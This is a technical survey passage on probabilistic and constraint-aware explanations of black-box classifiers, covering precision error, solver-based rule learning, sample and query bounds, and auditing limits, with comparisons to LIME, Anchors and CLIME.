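A less strict goal is an explanation that is usually right. Let x be the case, f the classifier, S a set of features and D a probability distribution over inputs. The *precision error* of S is

$$\operatorname{err}(S)=\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(z)\ne f(x)\,\big|\,z_S=x_S\bigr],$$

the probability that a random input z gets a different label, given that it agrees with the case on the features in S. Earlier definitions assumed that every input was equally likely. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, allow any distribution, so D can also describe the neighborhood of a case or a region that the user has chosen.

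The table gives the precision errors for the unmarried student under 35, who gets a "yes":

| Features in S | All eight inputs equally likely | Five permitted inputs equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| student | 3/4 | 0 |
| unmarried | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| under 35 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| unmarried, under 35 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing a tiny error can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the classifier outputs "yes" when the weights of the "yes" features add up to at least 1,250. If every feature is "yes", a sufficient explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. An explanation with only the first feature has a precision error below one in a million, because if the other 999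 are set at random, at least 250 of them will almost certainly be "yes".

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 queries on random inputs that match a given set of features are enough to estimate the set's precision error to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Finding the best set of at most k features is much harder. For neural networks, solving this problem exactly is hard for a complexity class above NP that combines searching for a set with counting the inputs on which it fails.

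### Turning explanation into rule learning

Koriche and colleagues replace this problem with an easier one. A set S defines a rule r that gives an input the same label as the case if the two match on S, and the other label otherwise. The *loss* of the rule is the probability that r(z) differs from f(z) for a random input z. Precision error is measured only over inputs that match S, whereas the loss is measured over all inputs, so a program can estimate the losses of all the candidate rules from one sample.

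Loss is only a rough guide to precision. When the five permitted inputs are equally likely, the one-condition rules based on "student", "unmarried" and "under 35" each have a loss of 1/5, because each mislabels one person. But the "student" rule has a precision error of 0, while the other two each have a precision error of 1/3. The "student" rule's one mistake is on someone it doesn't match, and such mistakes don't count toward precision error.

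To find the rule with the smallest loss on a set of samples, the method first compares each sample with the case being explained. It sets u_ij to 1 if sample i has the same value for feature j as the case, and v_i to 1 if sample i has the same label; otherwise they are 0. It then searches for at most k columns of u whose AND best predicts v. This is easy when some set of columns predicts v perfectly and there is no size limit, because the method can drop every column that is 0 in any sample with v = 1 and keep the rest.

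When no set fits perfectly, as usually happens, the problem is NP-hard. The size limit alone makes it hard. To exclude a sample with the wrong label, a rule must include at least one feature on which that sample differs from the case. Choosing k features that exclude all such samples is a version of set cover, which is NP-hard.

Koriche and colleagues give the problem to a constraint solver. The variable X_j is 1 if the rule uses feature j, K is the number of features used, and U_i is 1 if the rule mislabels sample i. The solver minimizes the sum of the U_i subject to

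$$\sum_j X_j=K\le k,\qquad U_i=1\iff\begin{cases}\sum_j X_ju_{ij}<K & \text{if } v_i=1,\\[2pt] \sum_j X_ju_{ij}=K & \text{if } v_i=0.\end{cases}$$

In words, the rule is wrong on a sample with the same label as the case if it fails to match it, and wrong on a sample with a different label if it matches it. (The published constraint only requires the sum of the X_j to be at most K. Read literally, this would allow a rule that never applies to anything.)

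A solver may not be necessary when the number of features is moderate. With 60 features, the average in their experiments, a program could try all of the roughly 6 million rules with at most five conditions. The largest dataset had 352 features, which give about 44 billion such rules.

### A bound that holds on average

With d features, the published analysis requires

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(k\ln d+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

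samples. The loss of the rule that the solver returns is then within ε of the smallest possible loss, with probability at least 1−δ. For 60 features, five conditions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 4,833 queries. Doubling the number of features adds only about 700.

Koriche and colleagues then claim that the average precision error, over cases drawn at random from D, is no larger than the loss, but they stress that this need not hold for each case. A rule's precision error can be as large as its loss divided by the probability that an input matches it. If the loss is 2% and the rule matches 5% of inputs, the error could be as high as 40%.

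Even the claim about the average seems to need a correction. The proof keeps the rule fixed while the case varies, but the method learns a new rule for each case. Suppose a bank approves an application only if the applicant has a stable income and low debt. The four combinations are equally likely, and a rule may have at most one condition. For the approved applicant, the best rule is "approve if income is stable" (or the equivalent rule for debt), with a loss of 1/4 and a precision error of 1/2. For each refused applicant, the solver may return "refuse everyone", which also has the smallest possible loss (1/4) and has a precision error of 1/4. The average precision error over the four combinations is then 5/16, which is more than 1/4.

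Doubling the bound makes it correct. Suppose every rule has a loss of at most L, and a share p of inputs has the label "approve". If p is greater than L, the precision error for each of these inputs is at most L/(L + p), so together they add at most pL/(L + p) to the average, which is less than L. If p is at most L, they add at most p. The same holds for the refusals, so the average precision error is at most 2L.

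In 2021, Blanc, Lange and Tan published an earlier query algorithm with a guarantee that holds on average across cases. As Koriche, Lagniez and Tran describe it, the algorithm learns a decision tree that imitates the classifier and explains each case by the tests on the path to its leaf. If the tree rarely disagrees with the classifier, the explanation has a low precision error for most randomly chosen cases, but the error can still be high for some. If a leaf contains 90 refused applicants and 10 approved ones, its path has a precision error of 10% for the refused applicants and 90% for the approved ones.

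The tree algorithm runs in polynomial time if a suitable tree exists whose depth is polynomial in the average size of the smallest sufficient explanations. Koriche and colleagues still considered it too slow in practice, which was one reason they used a solver in 2024.

### Results against Anchors

The 2024 experiments used neural networks trained on 25 datasets, with 100 cases from each. The full formulation had a lower average precision error than Anchors on all 25. A reduced version, which counts only mistakes on samples with a different label from the case, was faster but usually less precise. These are some of the results with at most five conditions and 1,000 samples:

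| Dataset | Full formulation | Reduced version | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Credit approval | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Adult census | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Nomao | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Primary tumor | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over Anchors. Koriche and colleagues report that Anchors' rules sometimes predicted a different label from the one the classifier gave the case. An error of 0.97 means that nearly all matching inputs had the opposite label, which suggests that such mismatches explain much of the gap. The measurements may also be noisy, because the researchers estimated precision error from 1,000 uniform random inputs, and only about 31 of these would match a rule with five conditions.

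The guarantee on these results is also loose. For 60 features, 1,000 samples support a tolerance no tighter than 0.22. The guarantee also assumes the solver finds the best rule, but on 16 of the 25 datasets the average running time was at or just below the 60-second limit, so many rules may not have been optimal. Anchors ran in less than a second.

### A guarantee for each case

In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues extended the approach to short linear explanations. Each feature is coded as +1 or −1, and the explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero. The weighted sum for the case x must equal the classifier's output exactly (w·x = f(x)). In their example, a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, with a low debt ratio contributing −3 points and a short credit history +11. The weights show that the two factors move the rate in opposite directions, which a set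 of features alone could not show.

The precision error of a linear explanation, which they call relevance error, covers all inputs with the same weighted sum as the case. To generate inputs near the case, the method keeps each feature's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)) and flips it otherwise, independently of the other features. A larger σ keeps the inputs closer to the case. If F is the average squared gap between w·z and f(z), divided by 4, then

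$$\text{relevance error}\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\,F.$$

Unlike the 2024 bound, this one holds for every case. A share of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k) of random inputs agrees with the case on all k features, so a gap that is small on average over all inputs cannot be very large among the inputs with the same sum. However, the multiplier can make the bound loose. With five features, it is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2. On the Adult data at σ = 1, F was 0.152, so the bound was about 0.73, while the measured relevance error was 0.094.

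The researchers fitted the weights in two ways. An exact solver proved its answer was the best for the sample on every dataset with up to 69 features, but in only 2 of 60 cases on the larger ones. A faster approximate method, run on a graphics processor, gave almost the same errors in at most 0.14 seconds.

LIME, fitted to the same samples, often had a smaller F because it doesn't have to match the classifier exactly at the case. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On credit approval data, LIME's error was 0.043, against 0.007 for the exact solver. More samples did not help LIME, which did worse with 100,000 samples than the new methods did with 100 on all four datasets where the researchers varied the number.

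The theory requires far more samples than seem to be enough in practice. With 100 features, five nonzero weights, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound for the exact solver is about 2.9 million samples. The main experiments used 5,000, and the errors stopped improving somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000. For the approximate method on the Adult data, with a tolerance of 0.01, the theory requires around 10¹¹ samples. These bounds have to hold for every possible explanation and any classifier, including classifiers much worse than those tested. A user who relies on 5,000 samples therefore has good experimental evidence but not the theorem's guarantee.

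### Explaining the classifier as a whole

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, published in November, look for one set K of features that largely determines the classifier's decisions across all inputs. As in Bassan and colleagues' explanations of a whole classifier, the error is the chance that a random input and another that shares its values on K get different labels. If the labels are +1 and −1, and f_K(x) is the average label among inputs that agree with x on K, this error is

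$$\operatorname{err}(K)=\tfrac12\left(1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_K(x)^2\bigr]\right).$$

It is zero when everyone who shares the same values on K gets the same label.

A greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when an even number of three features are true. Knowing all three determines the label, but knowing only one or two doesn't help predict it. Koriche and Bounia find such combinations with Fourier analysis, which splits the classifier into contributions from individual features, pairs, triples and so on. Their algorithm estimates the large contributions from queries, discards features with little influence, and tries every small set of the remaining features. With probability at least 1−δ, the error of the set it returns is within ε of the best possible.

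The new algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs on artificial classifiers that depended on a hidden combination like this. The greedy search found it in 7 of the 120 runs where the combination had at least two features. The difference was much smaller on nine real datasets, where the new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211. The greedy search's error on these datasets was never more than 0.018 above the best.

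The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. Even with 100 times fewer samples than the theory prescribes, a run with five features took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets for which the main results give times, while the greedy search took a fraction of a second. By the published formula, a run with 20 yes/no features and a limit of five made about 35 billion queries, which would take 11 years at 10 milliseconds per query. There are only about a million possible inputs with 20 such features, so querying every one would have taken far fewer queries. The experiments are therefore a good test of the guarantee but don't show that the algorithm is practical.

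### Adding the user's constraints

None of these three papers adds user-defined constraints to its method. The rest of this section uses their proofs to work out what would happen if a user added such constraints. No experiment in the papers tests these conclusions.

The obvious way to impose a constraint φ is through the distribution D. A sampler for φ would supply the inputs, so every probability would be taken over inputs that satisfy φ. In the student example, this changes the precision error of "student" from 3/4 to 0.

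The experiments would have benefited from integrity constraints. The 2024 paper divided each numeric feature into three bins, gave each bin a yes/no variable, and set all the variables independently at random. A random setting puts a feature in exactly one bin with probability 3/8. The iris dataset has four features, and so 12 variables, which means only about 2% of the queries described a possible flower. With 20 such features, the share would be about one in 330 million. The September 2026 paper also flips bin variables independently. On its California housing data, with eight features in four bins each, about one query in 1,500 was possible at σ = 1. An integrity constraint requiring exactly one bin per feature would fix this, and the program could satisfy it without a solver by picking one bin for each feature.

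The 2024 sample bound would hold under any constraint, because its proof works for every distribution as long as the samples are independent. The solver formulation would also stay the same, since it uses only the labeled samples. The average guarantee, with its factor of 2, would then apply to cases drawn from the region the same way the samples were. With a uniform sampler, the average would be over permitted combinations, which may differ greatly from an average over a bank's clients.

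For the linear explanations, weighted sampling can restrict the neighborhood distribution to the region. Each feature value gets a weight of 1 if it matches the case and e^(−σ) if it does not, and the circuit-based sampler WAPS accepts such weights. The bound on the average squared gap would still hold for the exact solver, but with a different multiplier, because the current one assumes independent features. The general multiplier is 1 divided by the probability that a random input agrees with the case on the chosen features. For "student" at σ = 1, the student rule raises it from 1.37 to 1.69, because the rule excludes most of the inputs that describe students. If the user's constraint fixes a feature, including that feature in the explanation does not increase the multiplier. The user can estimate the multiplier with the sampler, without querying the classifier.

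The proof that the search in the faster approximate method converges would fail, because it assumes independent features. The method might still work well, but the user would have to check its result on new samples.

Constraints cause the most trouble for the global explanations. The error formula holds for any distribution, but the search works only if the features are independent. To estimate a contribution, the algorithm combines parts of different records into pairs of inputs that share some features and differ in others, then queries them. Combining "student" from one permitted record with "married" from another produces an impossible record. Constraints on single features, such as an age range, do not cause this problem.

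One way around this would be to merge linked features. Student status, marital status and age group could become a single feature with five permitted values, which would be independent of the other features if no constraint linked it to them. The guarantee would then apply again, but the explanation could only name the merged feature as a whole. Merging could also require more samples, because the number needed grows with c^(2k), where c is the largest number of values that any feature has. With a limit of k = 3 features, going from two values to five would multiply the number of samples by about 244. Koriche and Bounia leave more general dependencies between features as an open problem.

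### What an almost-uniform sampler does to the error

Suppose the sampler has a tolerance of η, so that each permitted input's probability is within a factor 1 + η of equal. The loss of any fixed rule can then be wrong by the same factor. A precision error can be wrong by more, because it is a ratio of two probabilities, and the sampler may make one too large and the other too small. If e is the precision error under the sampler's distribution, the true error under uniform sampling is at most

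$$\frac{(1+\eta)^2e}{1-e+(1+\eta)^2e}.$$

With η = 0.05, a precision error of 5% could really be 5.5%. With η = 16, the setting in UniGen3's published tests, it could be 94%. UniGen3's samples looked much closer to uniform than η = 16 guarantees, but a user who wants the guarantee has to use the stated tolerance.

The bias also affects which rule the solver picks. If the best rule has a loss of L* under uniform sampling, the loss of the learned rule is at most

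$$(1+\eta)^2L^*+(1+\eta)\varepsilon.$$

For L* = 0.10, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is 0.163, compared with 0.15 for a perfectly uniform sampler. The average precision error could be up to twice as large.

A user who cares about one particular case can test its rule directly instead of relying on an average. After the program has chosen the rule, the user adds its conditions to φ, samples the smaller region and queries the classifier there. If 299 new uniform samples all have the same label as the case, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the rule's precision error is below 1%. With an almost-uniform sampler, the limit becomes (1 + η) × 1%, since every sample matches the rule and the ratio disappears. The test works for a rule from any source, including Anchors, but the user has to draw the samples after the rule is chosen.

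## Why flexibility, guarantees and low cost are hard to combine

A rule that has passed 299 random tests may still fail on almost 1% of the inputs it matches. A user who can only query the classifier must try every matching input to rule out failures. This limit is a theorem about information, so faster computers can't remove it. The hardness results for solvers are also theorems, but they describe the worst case and assume that P ≠ NP. Other obstacles only reflect the limits of today's tools, such as verifiers that time out and samplers that need hours for some formulas. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would greatly speed up methods that read the classifier, but it would not reduce the number of queries needed when the user can only query it.

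### One exception among 2ⁿ inputs

Suppose a program has to decide whether a classifier with n yes/no features outputs "no" for every input. Even if every query so far has returned "no" and only one input remains untried, the classifier could still output "yes" for that input, so a proof takes all 2ⁿ queries. Choosing queries at random barely helps, because a program that tries q of N inputs finds a single exception with probability q/N. A 95% chance of finding it therefore takes 95% of the inputs.

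*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* describes exhaustive search as the only way to test whether an explanation of a black box is sufficient. But constraints reduce the number of inputs to search. In the student example, the only permitted record that matches "student" is the case itself, so the query that produced the decision already proves the explanation. "Unmarried and under 35" matches two permitted records and needs one more query. At 10 milliseconds per query, a program can check 100,000 inputs in 17 minutes. A proof for an arbitrary black box is therefore practical only if the constraints and the explanation together leave few inputs to check.

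Ordinary training may be unlikely to produce an exception for one input among billions. But a dishonest vendor could build in such an exception on purpose, and the argument applies to that vendor's classifier too.

### How rare an exception random queries can catch

Random queries are much cheaper if the user only wants to rule out exceptions above some frequency. If a share η of the region has a different label, m independent uniform queries all miss it with probability (1−η)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ηm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to make

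$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

queries. The table gives the numbers for 95% confidence, with 10 milliseconds per query.

| Frequency of exceptions | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in 2⁵⁰ | about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | a million years |

After 3,000 queries with the same label, the chance of having missed exceptions that make up one input in a million is still 99.7%.

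How often an exception occurs depends on the region being sampled, so a constraint can make a rare exception common. Suppose a classifier with 20 yes/no features gives an unusual label only when all 20 have particular values. Uniform sampling over all inputs produces that combination about once in a million draws. If the user's constraint fixes ten of the features at those values, the combination appears about once in 1,024 draws, and about 3,100 queries will probably find it. This works only if the user suspects the right part of the region.

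*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* reaches the same limit for numerical features, where even a small cube contains infinitely many inputs. Each input in the cube being certified has a fidelity score. If F is the share of the cube where the score is within a chosen margin of its minimum, Q queries drawn uniformly at random miss all those inputs with probability at most e^(−QF). The most elaborate version of the method concentrates its queries around the worst inputs found so far. That should help when the score falls gradually toward a bad spot, but the scores around an isolated exception don't fall in a way that would guide the search to it.

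### Auditing explanations without choosing the queries

A bank's customers usually cannot query its classifier at will. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what customers could learn by pooling the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation consists of a region around the customer's case and a simple classifier that should match the bank's classifier there. An auditor chooses a threshold γ and uses the pooled data to estimate the share of explanations that are wrong for at least a fraction γ of the people in their region.

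To check an explanation, the auditor needs other customers who fall in its region. If the region holds a share λ of the population, only nλ of n customers do so on average. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest such share among all the explanations their *locality*. They prove that for any auditing method and any λ, some classifier and some explanations with locality λ make the estimate wrong with probability at least 1/3 if

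$$n\le\frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{\,1-8\varepsilon}},$$

where ε is the larger of the auditor's two tolerances, one for γ and one for the estimated share. The number of customers needed therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. An auditing method that they also describe needs roughly 1/λ customers, multiplied by factors for the tolerances, so audits are feasible when regions are large.

The number of features affects how small the regions have to be, although it does not appear in the bound. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. If a linear explanation applies in a ball around a point on the outer sphere, it either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the population. With 50 features, that fraction is at most one person in 2.4 × 10²³.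 For the hardest classifier at that locality, with tolerances of 0.01, the bound exceeds 10¹⁸ customers.

The theorem assumes tolerances below 1/48, γ below 1/3, and a locality smaller than the square of the second tolerance. It also assumes that every possible record has at least one feature whose exact value has probability zero, such as a weight measured to unlimited precision. Data with only yes/no features fails this condition, so the theorem does not cover the Boolean regions that CLIME, the constrained version of LIME, accepts.

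More importantly, the auditor in the theorem receives customers at random and cannot invent new ones. A user with query access can sample the region directly, so the number of queries needed to certify a surrogate doesn't depend on how many real people the region contains. For customers without query access, a user-defined constraint may make auditing easier. If the bank gives one explanation for all clients it has never contacted, every such client can help test it, whereas a small ball around one client may contain no other clients. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that passing the audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since explanations that match the classifier can still mislead.

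### How much one query can reveal

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat LIME's random switching of features as communication: the explanation is a message, and the classifier's outputs are a noisy transmission of it. If exactly k of d features matter, there are $\binom{d}{k}$ candidate sets, and identifying the right one takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. If no query conveys more than C bits, the number of queries T has to satisfy

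$$T>\frac{1}{C}\log_2\binom{d}{k}\approx\frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}.$$

If 5 of 60 features matter, there are about 5.5 million candidate sets, so identifying the right one takes about 22.4 bits of information. A yes/no label provides at most one bit, so at least 23 queries are needed. This minimum barely restricts a method that routinely makes 5,000 queries.

The bound matters more when the outputs are noisy. In the paper's linear model, each output is the sum of the weights of the features left on, plus random noise. One query then conveys ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the variance of the sum and σ² is the variance of the noise. The example needs about 45 queries if V equals σ², and about 3,100 if V is only 1% of σ². Giving a weight to every feature requires a number of queries at least proportional to d.

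As the problem grows, the probability of identifying the wrong set tends to 1 if there are too few queries for the amount of information required, whereas with enough queries, comparing all the candidate sets succeeds with a probability that tends to 1. In a test with two relevant features out of 12, this comparison began to succeed close to the predicted number of queries. The lasso, which LIME uses to select features, needed more. A better algorithm could reduce the number of extra queries, because they are due to a limit of the lasso rather than of the queries themselves.

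The theorem assumes fresh random noise on every query, but most classifiers always return the same output for the same input. For them, the "noise" is the part of the output that a linear explanation cannot fit. Karakaya and Ercetin model this part as random too, and state that this gives a lower bound on how much information a query provides. Proving that fewer queries must fail would require an upper bound, so for a deterministic classifier the formula is a useful benchmark but not a proof of impossibility.

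Their image experiments have a similar weakness. With 300 queries, the recovered explanation was accurate when the image was divided into a few large superpixels, got rapidly worse beyond about 150, and was useless by about 300. But the method fitted a weight to every superpixel by ridge regression, which performs poorly anyway when there are as many weights as queries. A second experiment, which used the lasso, is more convincing. Its accuracy fell when the bits required exceeded the estimated bits supplied.

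The theorem also assumes that the explainer may switch off any combination of features, so it does not directly cover constrained regions. The lower bound should still hold, because forbidding some combinations cannot increase the information gained from the best query. If the constraint fixes some features, the bound falls because fewer candidate sets remain. The positive result does not carry over, however. In the bank data, "never contacted" and "time since last contact undefined" have the same value in every permitted record, so permitted queries cannot reveal which of them the classifier uses.

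### Narrowing the region until the score looks good

A user who gets a poor fidelity score can narrow the region and try again, as Shrotri and colleagues did when they raised CLIME's average fidelity on the Adult data from 0.68 to 0.98. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that narrowing the region until it contains only the case itself always allows a perfect explanation, but a worthless one, because it only repeats the decision.

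Narrowing the region can raise a surrogate's fidelity by excluding the inputs it explains badly. Suppose a surrogate has a fidelity of 0.80 over the original region and 0.98 over the 60% of it that the user keeps. Its fidelity on the other 40% must then be (0.80 − 0.6 × 0.98)/0.4 = 0.53, little better than a coin flip. The narrower explanation may be accurate, but it no longer covers the people whose decisions were hardest to explain. Reporting the share of the original region that remains, next to the fidelity, would show how much was excluded. CLIME could estimate that share by counting how many of the original samples satisfy the new constraint, which takes no queries to the classifier.

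Trying more regions also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Suppose a user tries up to 20 regions, the true fidelity is 0.90 in every one, and each score comes from 100 new queries. Each region has a 5.8% chance of scoring at least 0.95, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will is 69%. A user who stops at the first such score will therefore probably have one to report, and presenting it as the result of a single test would be misleading because it arose by chance.

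A simple correction is to divide the allowed error probability among the attempts. If each of r certificates fails with probability at most δ/r, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, whatever the regions have in common. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of queries per attempt that keeps a score from exceeding the true fidelity by ν or more is then

$$m=\frac{\ln(r/\delta)}{2\nu^2}.$$

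For ν = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, a single attempt takes 600 queries, while each of 20 attempts takes 1,199. The number of queries per attempt grows only with the logarithm of r, the number of attempts. The same correction for 20 attempts would increase CLIME's threshold check from 294 queries to 588.

Users rarely know in advance how many attempts they will make, so they can allow attempt j an error probability of δ/(j(j+1)). These values add up to at most δ for any number of attempts. The first attempt then takes 738 queries and the twentieth takes 1,808. The guarantee still holds when each new region depends on earlier results, as long as the user fixes the region and the surrogate before drawing the samples that certify them. Users can also explore without certifying anything, then certify only the final choice with 600 new queries. If the result is unsatisfactory and the user resumes the search,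 the next certificate counts as a second attempt.

The search for trust regions needs the same care. It tests a series of cubes, making the next one larger or smaller depending on the last result. Its published bound limits the chance of wrongly passing any given bad cube, so a user who wants a guarantee for the cube the search returns should add up the error probabilities of all the cubes it could test.

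### The methods compared

The table lists the main methods. The last row covers the solver-based approach in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva. Yu and colleagues extended this approach with constraints.

| Method | Constraints | Access to the classifier | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | queries | none | queries |
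| Anchors | none | queries | estimated precision, no limit on length | queries |
| MUSE | a list of features | labels of existing records | none | search for rules |
| Perturb-and-project | linear inequalities, limits on changes | gradients or tree thresholds | none, and may not finish | repeated projection |
| MACE | logical formulas with arithmetic | whole model as a formula | nearest counterfactual, within a tolerance | solver time |
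| GeCo | if-then rules | queries | none on distance | queries |
| *ReasonX* | linear inequalities | a decision tree, or queries to train one | exact for the tree, estimated for a black box | integer programming |
| CLIME | any Boolean formula | queries | statistical, for fidelity | sampling and queries |
| Trust regions | cubes | queries | statistical, weak for rare failures | queries |
| Rules from Koriche and colleagues | none so far | queries | statistical, on average over cases | solver time |
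| Sufficient explanations from a sample | any the sampler accepts | queries | proved for the sample only | sampling and queries |
| Sufficient explanations from a solver | any Boolean formula | whole model as a formula | proved for every permitted input | solver time |

No method in the table both accepts arbitrary Boolean constraints and gives a proof for the whole region using only queries. By the exhaustive-query argument, any such method would be impractical for large regions. *ReasonX* illustrates the compromise of using a surrogate. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming*, its 2023 version, assumed that the surrogate tree imitated the black box well, while the 2026 version checks this with random queries.

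### Making constraints cheaper

A user who asks many questions about the same data can compile the integrity constraints into a circuit once and reuse it, as the sampler WAPS allows. This avoids recompiling them for each explanation but does not reduce the number of queries needed for a new region.

Old labels can be reused when the user narrows the region. If the user has 5,000 labeled samples drawn uniformly from a region and narrows it to a fifth of its size, about 1,000 of them lie in the new region and are uniformly distributed there. These samples can be used to fit the new surrogate without any new labels. They can also certify a surrogate, but only if their labels were not used to choose either the surrogate or the new constraint.

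Restricting the constraint language makes sampling easier. Drawing uniformly from a box takes no solver. For linear inequalities, *ReasonX* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the region in small random steps. A looser restriction would let constraints link features only within small groups, as the bank's rules do. A program could then sample the whole region uniformly by listing the permitted combinations in each group and picking one at random from each list. Limiting clauses to two variables would not help, because counting the solutions is still hard.

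None of this solves the problem of hidden exceptions, which arises even without constraints. The user has to either know something about the classifier or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Knowing something about the classifier

Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, define a black box as the set of all classifiers that fit what the user knows. In their example, a conference uses a classifier to accept or reject papers based on whether they are significant, original, clear and anonymous. An author knows that the classifier accepts papers with all four properties, rejects any that are not anonymous, and never rejects a paper that has every property of an accepted one. The classifier accepts a paper that is significant, original and anonymous but unclear. Two of the classifiers that fit what the author knows have no minimal explanation of this decision in common.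 One accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, so its explanation is "original and anonymous". The other accepts anonymous papers that are significant, so its explanation is "significant and anonymous".

Because the classifier is monotone (an extra property never turns an acceptance into a rejection), the author needs only two more queries to find out whether significance and originality are necessary. The first is about a paper that is only original and anonymous. If the classifier accepts it, significance is unnecessary, and a query about a paper that is only anonymous shows whether originality is unnecessary too. If the classifier rejects it, significance is necessary, and a query about a paper that is only significant and anonymous shows whether originality is also necessary.

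For monotone classifiers with many features, *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) gives an algorithm that can find an explanation with fewer than one query per feature. If every decision has a sufficient explanation with at most k of the n features, the algorithm finds one of that size using a number of queries proportional to k log n, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. For 1,000 features and k = 5, k log₂ n is about 50. The explanation it finds may not be the shortest for that decision, and finding the shortest can take on the order of $\binom{n}{k}$ queries, or about 8 trillion in this example.

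Knowing only that short explanations exist also helps. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that if every decision has a sufficient explanation with at most k features, then a classifier that outputs both labels outputs each of them on at least a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs. This remains true after fixing some features, so if a set of features isn't sufficient, at least 2^(−k) of the inputs that match it are exceptions, meaning that they get a different label. With k = 5, that is at least 1/32 of the matching inputs. If 95 random matching inputs all have the same label, the user can therefore be 95% confident that there are no exceptions. Without knowing that short explanations exist, the user could only conclude from the same queries that exceptions make up at most about 3% of the matching inputs.

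That is a test of one set chosen in advance. Choosing among all 5.5 million sets of five features out of 60, from one random sample, takes about 19,000 queries. (The published bound would give 583, but its proof overlooks that a sampled input can rule out a set only if the input matches the case on that set.) The number of queries still grows exponentially with k. Blanc and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of 2ᵏ queries when n is large enough, using classifiers that output "yes" only for a hidden combination of k feature values. Every query returns "no" until one hits that combination, so the earlier answers don't show which features matter.

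These results assume that the program may query every combination of features, so they can fail under constraints. Suppose there are 20 yes/no features, and a constraint requires every student to have all the other 19. The region then has 2¹⁹ + 1 = 524,289 inputs, only one of which is a student. If the classifier outputs "no" for students and "yes" for everyone else, a single feature explains every decision, but 95 queries drawn uniformly at random from the region would almost certainly miss the one "no". Monotone classifiers are easier to combine with constraints, since one query per feature is still enough to explain a "yes" when the constraint is min-closed.

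Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the plausible classifiers could predict. Anchors are uninformative when the classifier could be any decision tree, but become informative when the tree's depth is limited. Counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative when the function's gradients and curvature are small.

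Such knowledge has to come from the way the developer built the model or from an inspector with access to it, because queries cannot supply it. A classifier that outputs "no" for every input except one in the middle of the range is not monotone, but only a query on that input would reveal this. For a bank choosing a model, requiring monotonicity or limited depth may be the most effective way to make later explanations trustworthy, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

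### Accepting a promise that holds on average

Someone who cannot restrict the classifier can settle for explanations that are mostly right for most cases. The guarantee for the 2021 algorithm by Blanc, Lange and Tan allows bad explanations for a share ε of cases, and allows even the good ones to be wrong for a share ε of the inputs they match.

Both shares refer to the uniform distribution over all inputs, which Blanc and colleagues call a significant shortcoming. Under constraints, this can make the guarantee meaningless. Only about one combination in 12,089 satisfies twenty copies of the student rule, so with ε = 0.01 the algorithm could fail on every permitted input and still meet its guarantee. An average is informative about the permitted region only if it is taken over that region, as it would be if the rule learner of Koriche and colleagues drew its samples from there.

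An average over the right region is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's explanations are generally sound. It is much less useful to an applicant whose own explanation may be unsound. The applicant would learn more from testing that explanation directly, if the bank allowed it.
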